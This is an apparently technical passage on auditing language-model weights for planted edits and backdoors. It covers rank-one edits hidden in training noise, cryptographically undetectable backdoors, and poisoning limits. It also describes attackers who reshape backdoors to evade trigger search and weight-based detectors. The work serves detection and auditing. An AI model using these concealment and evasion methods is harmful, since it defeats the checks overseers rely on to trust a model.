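Reordering the hidden units leaves M unchanged, since W_out Pᵀ P W_in = W_out W_in. Trained models share part of this product, a multiple of the identity matrix, even if they have no common ancestor. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract it:

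R = M − (tr(M)/d) I,

where d is the length of a token's vector and tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries of M. R, rescaled to length 1, is the layer's signature. To compare two models, they pair up the layers with the most similar signatures and average the cosines.

In tests with GPT-2 models of about 30 million parameters, fine-tuned, pruned or compressed copies scored at least 0.855, and unrelated models scored at most 0.004. For Llama 2 7B, the chat version scored 0.995 and CodeLlama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models with the same architecture all scored below 0.001. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the hidden units of four public fine-tuned models, the score changed by less than one ten-millionth, while the ordinary cosine between the weights fell by more than 93 percent.

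The signature helps an auditor choose the right reference, but its average is too coarse to reveal a small edit. The average reflects how many layers two models share, but not which ones. Suppose an edit changes one layer's R by 5 percent, in a direction unrelated to the rest. That layer's cosine falls from 1 to about 0.9988, and the average over 32 layers falls by 0.00004. Llama 2's chat training lowered the average by 0.005, more than a hundred times as much. To find the edit, the auditor would still need to put the hidden units in order and subtract the weights matrix by matrix.

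## Must the shape give an edit away? The argument and its limits

The tests so far find some edits in some kinds of noise. To claim that they would find any edit, an auditor would need an argument like this one:

1. An edit with a specific effect is concentrated in some direction, entry or layer.
2. Honest noise is not concentrated in the same way.
3. The auditor knows what honest noise looks like.
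4. An editor who knows the test cannot cheaply reshape the edit to pass it.

If all four premises hold, every edit leaves a mark in ΔW that honest training would not leave, and the auditor recognises it. Each premise holds in some settings but not in others.

### Concentrated, but too weak to see

The minimum singular value of a ROME edit supports the idea that a specific effect needs a concentrated edit. An editor can divide an edit among several layers or spread a backdoor thinly over all the weights, but the combined changes must still respond to the trigger.

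A concentrated edit can still be too weak to stand out. If each entry of the running example's MLP output matrix has independent noise of standard deviation σ, the noise changes the output for an input of length 1 by a vector of length about 64σ. That change is spread over 4,096 dimensions, so it is typically only about σ in any one direction. A rank-one edit of norm 50σ aligned with the same input moves the output by 50σ in a single direction that the editor chooses. The edit's norm is below the 87.5σ needed to produce an outlying singular value, but its effect in the chosen direction is about 50 times the typical effect of the noise. So an auditor can't assume that an edit is harmless just because honest models differ by more.

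Whether such an edit can change the model's behaviour depends on σ. After 100 steps of pretraining, when noise is 1.9 percent of the matrix's norm, a 50σ edit is about 0.012 percent of that norm. The ROME edits in GPT-2 XL were probably at least 2 percent, more than a hundred times as large. In a full rerun, where noise is 134 percent of the norm, a 50σ edit is about 0.9 percent, nearly half the ROME figure. That could well be enough to change behaviour, especially if the edit is spread over several layers.

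### Backdoors with a proof of undetectability

Cryptographers have built backdoors that no practical test can find, given certain assumptions. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a loan classifier. The company delivers a model that works normally, but anyone with a secret key can get a loan by slightly changing the application. The paper calls a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. An auditor in the black-box setting can only query the model, while one in the white-box setting also sees every weight. The white-box guarantee is stronger because an auditor with the weights can also run every black-box test (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026).

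Goldwasser and colleagues have a black-box construction for any classifier, but they make no attempt to hide it from someone who reads the weights. Their white-box constructions cover networks with one hidden layer. One of them classifies an input x by

h(x) = sign(Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))).

The vectors gᵢ and phases bᵢ are random and fixed, so training sets only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker trains honestly but draws the hidden layer from a slightly different distribution, one with a periodic pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine, which reverses the decision. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain lattice problems, which also underlie newer encryption methods.

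Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that someone without the key to this construction can efficiently find input changes that work at least as well. Their own backdoor gives the key holder a large advantage, and even unlimited computing power would hardly help an auditor detect it. It requires a deep network whose first layer is a frozen random matrix A that compresses the input to fewer values. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, and the inputs must be whole numbers. The attacker picks a secret vector z with entries of +1 and −1, and draws A so that Az is almost zero. Adding z to any input then hardly changes the output, so the key holder can produce pairs of different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. This is much weaker than being able to make the model behave in a chosen way.

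The statistical distance between tampered and honest models is at most about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the guarantee needs m to be much smaller than n. In a demonstration on clothing images, m was 256 and n was 784, which makes the square root about 0.57. That is too large to guarantee much, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact distance at this size to future work.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, start from an image classifier that somebody else has already trained. They change only the fully connected layers at the end. If w is one of the weight columns they change, the two versions to tell apart are

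clean: w + η, and backdoored: w + η + ξs.

Here η is dense Gaussian noise, s is a secret direction with only a few nonzero entries, and ξ is a random strength. Detecting s is a sparse PCA problem, which means finding a direction of slightly increased variance that involves only a few coordinates. The direction must be too weak for the singular-value test to detect, since that test is an efficient algorithm. An auditor with unlimited time could find weaker directions by trying every possible set of coordinates, but there are about 10¹⁴² ways to choose 64 nonzero coordinates from 4,096.

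The attack worked on at least 93 percent of triggered images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Choudhary and colleagues tried three existing detectors on nine combinations of model and data set. On average, the detectors flagged backdoored and clean models at rates only 12 percentage points apart.

| Model | What the attacker changes | What the proof of undetectability assumes |
|---|---|---|
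| One hidden layer of random features | Random draws for the hidden layer | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Deep network with a frozen, compressing first layer | Random draws for the first layer | Much smaller output than input in that layer |
| Pretrained image classifier | Fully connected layers at the end | Sparse PCA is hard, and clean models contain added noise too |

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends the approach of Goldwasser and colleagues to modern image classifiers. None of these proofs covers a language model trained in the ordinary way. Choudhary and colleagues leave open whether suitable triggers exist for text. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) does cover language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues object that its method requires even honest models to contain deliberately scrambled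 circuits and is far from practical.

### What the proofs compare

The proofs assume an auditor who lacks a close reference. In the two constructions that tamper with random draws, the honest model's draws differ from the suspect's, as if the honest model came from another seed. An auditor who knows the declared seed can do better.

To see this, let G be the first layer that the seed should produce. An attacker can turn it into the matrix that Bogdanov and colleagues need by removing almost all of its response to z:

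A = G − (Gz − b)zᵀ/n,

where b is a vector of very small numbers. The edit A − G is a column times a row, so it has rank one. For n = 784, its norm is about 3.6 percent of G's. Without G, an auditor sees a matrix with practically the same singular values as an honest random matrix with 783 columns instead of 784. With G, the auditor sees the edit alone, because the layer is frozen and honest training adds no noise to it. The edit is as concentrated as possible, and it stays hidden only if the auditor has no exact reference.

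The result for pretrained classifiers is harder to avoid because it holds even if the auditor knows the original weights w. But subtracting w reveals the added noise η. Honest training would not add Gaussian noise to the last layers and leave every earlier layer unchanged, so an auditor who only wants to know whether the weights came from the declared training would reject both versions, including the harmless one. The proof becomes a serious obstacle when the noise in the auditor's own honest reproduction is large enough to hide η.

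### What poisoned data can install

An attacker who can only poison the training data has fewer options. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) concludes that a defender can always reconstruct the rule that decides which inputs count as triggers, if that rule enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples.

The proof starts with a model successfully trained on the poisoned examples, which fires on triggers and not on other inputs, including new ones. The training procedure has therefore learned from examples the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same procedure. The attacker can't use training to install a rule that is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn.

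Kaneko tested this with lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Under an easy rule, a list is a trigger if the number in one secret position is at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the attacker's models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. A harder rule used a weighted sum of all 16 numbers, with secret weights. The attacker's models learned most of their training examples, but on new lists both sides' models scored about 50 percent, which is chance.

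The defender in this proof needs labelled triggers, which an outside auditor usually lacks. Kaneko also tried to get them from the suspect model with an existing trigger-search method. When a trigger required several strings to appear together, the method worked with up to eight strings, failed in some runs with nine, and failed in most with ten.

Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing the rule and does not guarantee that the backdoor is visible in ΔW. It does rule out cryptographic protection for ordinary poisoned fine-tuning. Khilar regards the successful trigger search in small models as an example of what Kaneko proved. The proof does not cover attackers who write weights directly, as in rank-one edits and many localized trojans. Kaneko cites a construction by Draguns and colleagues (2024) that builds a cryptographic check into a transformer's weights. An auditor might notice such a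 check in ΔW and still be unable to find an input that passes it.

### When honest noise has a shape

As the rankings of clean fine-tunes showed, honest training tends to strengthen the same directions in a given base model whatever the task. Honestly trained models can even have something like a backdoor. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", which form when a model learns a false shortcut from its data, such as always associating cows with grass. Attackers can sometimes exploit these weaknesses like planted triggers, so an unusual direction in ΔW may be a flaw that nobody planted.

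The best reply is that the auditor can subtract a predictable shape. If the honest differences in the running example's matrix always use the same 20 output directions, the auditor can delete those directions from ΔW before testing it. An edit with an unrelated output direction loses on average only 20/4,096, or about 0.5 percent, of its energy. Khilar's correction of token scores works on a similar principle.

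Deleting the strong directions of honest noise works less well if the edit shares those directions. A planted fact has to affect later layers, and it probably does so through directions the model already uses. Deletion also fails if the strong directions differ from run to run, as they probably do in full reruns, because the auditor can't tell in advance which ones to delete.

### What one rerun leaves unknown

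An auditor who can afford only one rerun has a single difference, N + E, and no example of N alone. With two reruns, the difference between them gives one such example. More reruns show how much honest noise varies, but they do little to reduce it. To see why, write each rerun as a common average plus its own deviation. The suspect has its own deviation too, and averaging the reruns cannot remove that one. If all deviations are independent and equally large, subtracting the average of q reruns leaves noise of

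√(1 + 1/q)

times the size of one deviation. This falls from 1.41 for one rerun to 1 for infinitely many, a reduction of 29 percent.

For full reruns, even the average of many runs is a poor reference. The weights of two full runs have a cosine of about 0.11, so the average would have only about 11 percent of a single run's squared length. Subtracting it from the suspect's weights would leave a difference about 94 percent as long as the suspect's own weight vector, so even after many reruns the auditor would still be examining most of a trained model.

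A difference in training recipe causes errors even when the auditor has several clean models. Khilar, for example, got false alarms at a lower learning rate. Detection margins also varied with the base model. Backdoored models scored 2.2 to 12.3 times the alarm threshold in SmolLM2, and 1.34 to 4.52 times in Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the threshold came from a single clean model.

Adding clean models does not improve every rule. One of Khilar's earlier rules set a lower limit at 80 percent of the smallest change in any clean model, so each additional clean model could only loosen the rule or leave it unchanged. A rule based on how often honest models exceed a limit doesn't have this problem.

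The TrojAI programme, which Reese and colleagues review, gives the broadest evidence on how much reference models matter. It focused on finished models because users often cannot see the training data or process. Weight analysis was fast but worked best on small models with reference sets. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the trojan, needed much more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed on text.

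Weight analysis works poorly on large models, which seems to conflict with random matrix theory, where larger matrices make detection easier. Doubling both dimensions of the running example's matrix, for instance, would lower the smallest visible rank-one edit from about 1.1 to 0.8 percent of the noise's norm. But the theory assumes independent noise and a close reference, and most of TrojAI's detectors had to compare models with separate training histories. The programme's results are therefore strong evidence that a large model is hard to judge without a close reference, but much weaker evidence about replays.

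### Editors who know the test

Small-scale experiments have produced counterexamples to the claim that an attacker must sacrifice much to reshape an edit. Khilar built attackers who knew how the trigger search worked. One of them reduced the search's success from two of two backdoored models to none, at each of four attack settings. The backdoors still worked on every triggered prompt, and accuracy on ordinary prompts did not change. This test used only one training run for each trigger and setting. Another kind of attacker evaded the search in all 16 models tested.

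The weights still contained the evidence, however. In all eight models from the first test, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places that Khilar examined. The method lost the trigger when it combined the scores into a single answer. A short list of candidates would have included the trigger, but Khilar has not measured how many false alarms such a list would cause.

Khilar also considered three rules for choosing which layers to read, each based on how much the suspect's weights had changed in each layer. Low-effort attacks broke two of the rules, and Khilar expects the third to fail against a longer version of one of those attacks. An auditor should therefore choose the layers before looking at the suspect, so that the attacker has less influence over the choice.

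Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weight-based methods with behavioural methods, which compare outputs or internal vectors on ordinary text. One evasion hid the backdoors from the behavioural methods but hardly affected the best weight-based method. Other evasions did the reverse. No single method withstood both kinds of evasion, so an auditor should use both kinds of method, although an editor might also try to combine the evasions.

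Reshaping an edit can reduce a model's accuracy. In the experiments of Choudhary and colleagues, the backdoor lowered the accuracy of vision transformers by less than 1.5 percentage points on every data set. It lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, an older type of image classifier, by 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 9.1 points on photographs of house numbers. A buyer who knew the original accuracy would notice a loss of that size. But a short round of fine-tuning on clean data recovered most of it, and on CIFAR-10 the backdoor survived the fine-tuning in two of the three types of model.

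### Replay, repeated fine-tune and full rerun

In a replay, an auditor hardly needs the argument from shape, because an edit made within a replayed block and strong enough to matter is too large to pass as noise. Jin and colleagues found that the smallest working edits were orders of magnitude larger than the recomputation error. To hide an edit, an editor would have to make it that much smaller, and reshaping it would not help.

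Replays have a different weakness, which is that they start from a recorded checkpoint, so every later step can replay perfectly even if the developer tampered with the initial random weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the auditor supply the random numbers, the developer prove they are genuine, or several independent servers generate them together. With a public seed and public code, the auditor can also regenerate the initial weights, as Chang and colleagues did for their 1-billion-parameter model. A replay also won't reveal poisoned examples in the published data, since an honest run would learn from them in the same way.

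Suppose an auditor compares a suspect fine-tune with several honest runs from the same base, with the same recipe and different seeds. A strong direction that appears in the suspect and in none of the honest runs is good evidence of undeclared training, and what the direction represents may indicate the purpose of that training. The absence of such a direction is much weaker evidence of honesty, because the editor may have known about the test or trained the backdoor into directions that also appear in honest runs. The auditor can still easily find large factual edits by their size alone.

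The argument mostly fails when the auditor has only a finished model and full reruns to compare it with. A ROME edit of ordinary strength can go undetected among the strong directions of the noise, a light fine-tune changes the weights far less than the noise does, and further reruns barely help. The auditor can still test a specific suspicion, such as that a particular fact was edited, although the strong directions make that harder too. Getting the developer's intermediate checkpoints would be much better, because the auditor could then replace one full rerun with many short replays.
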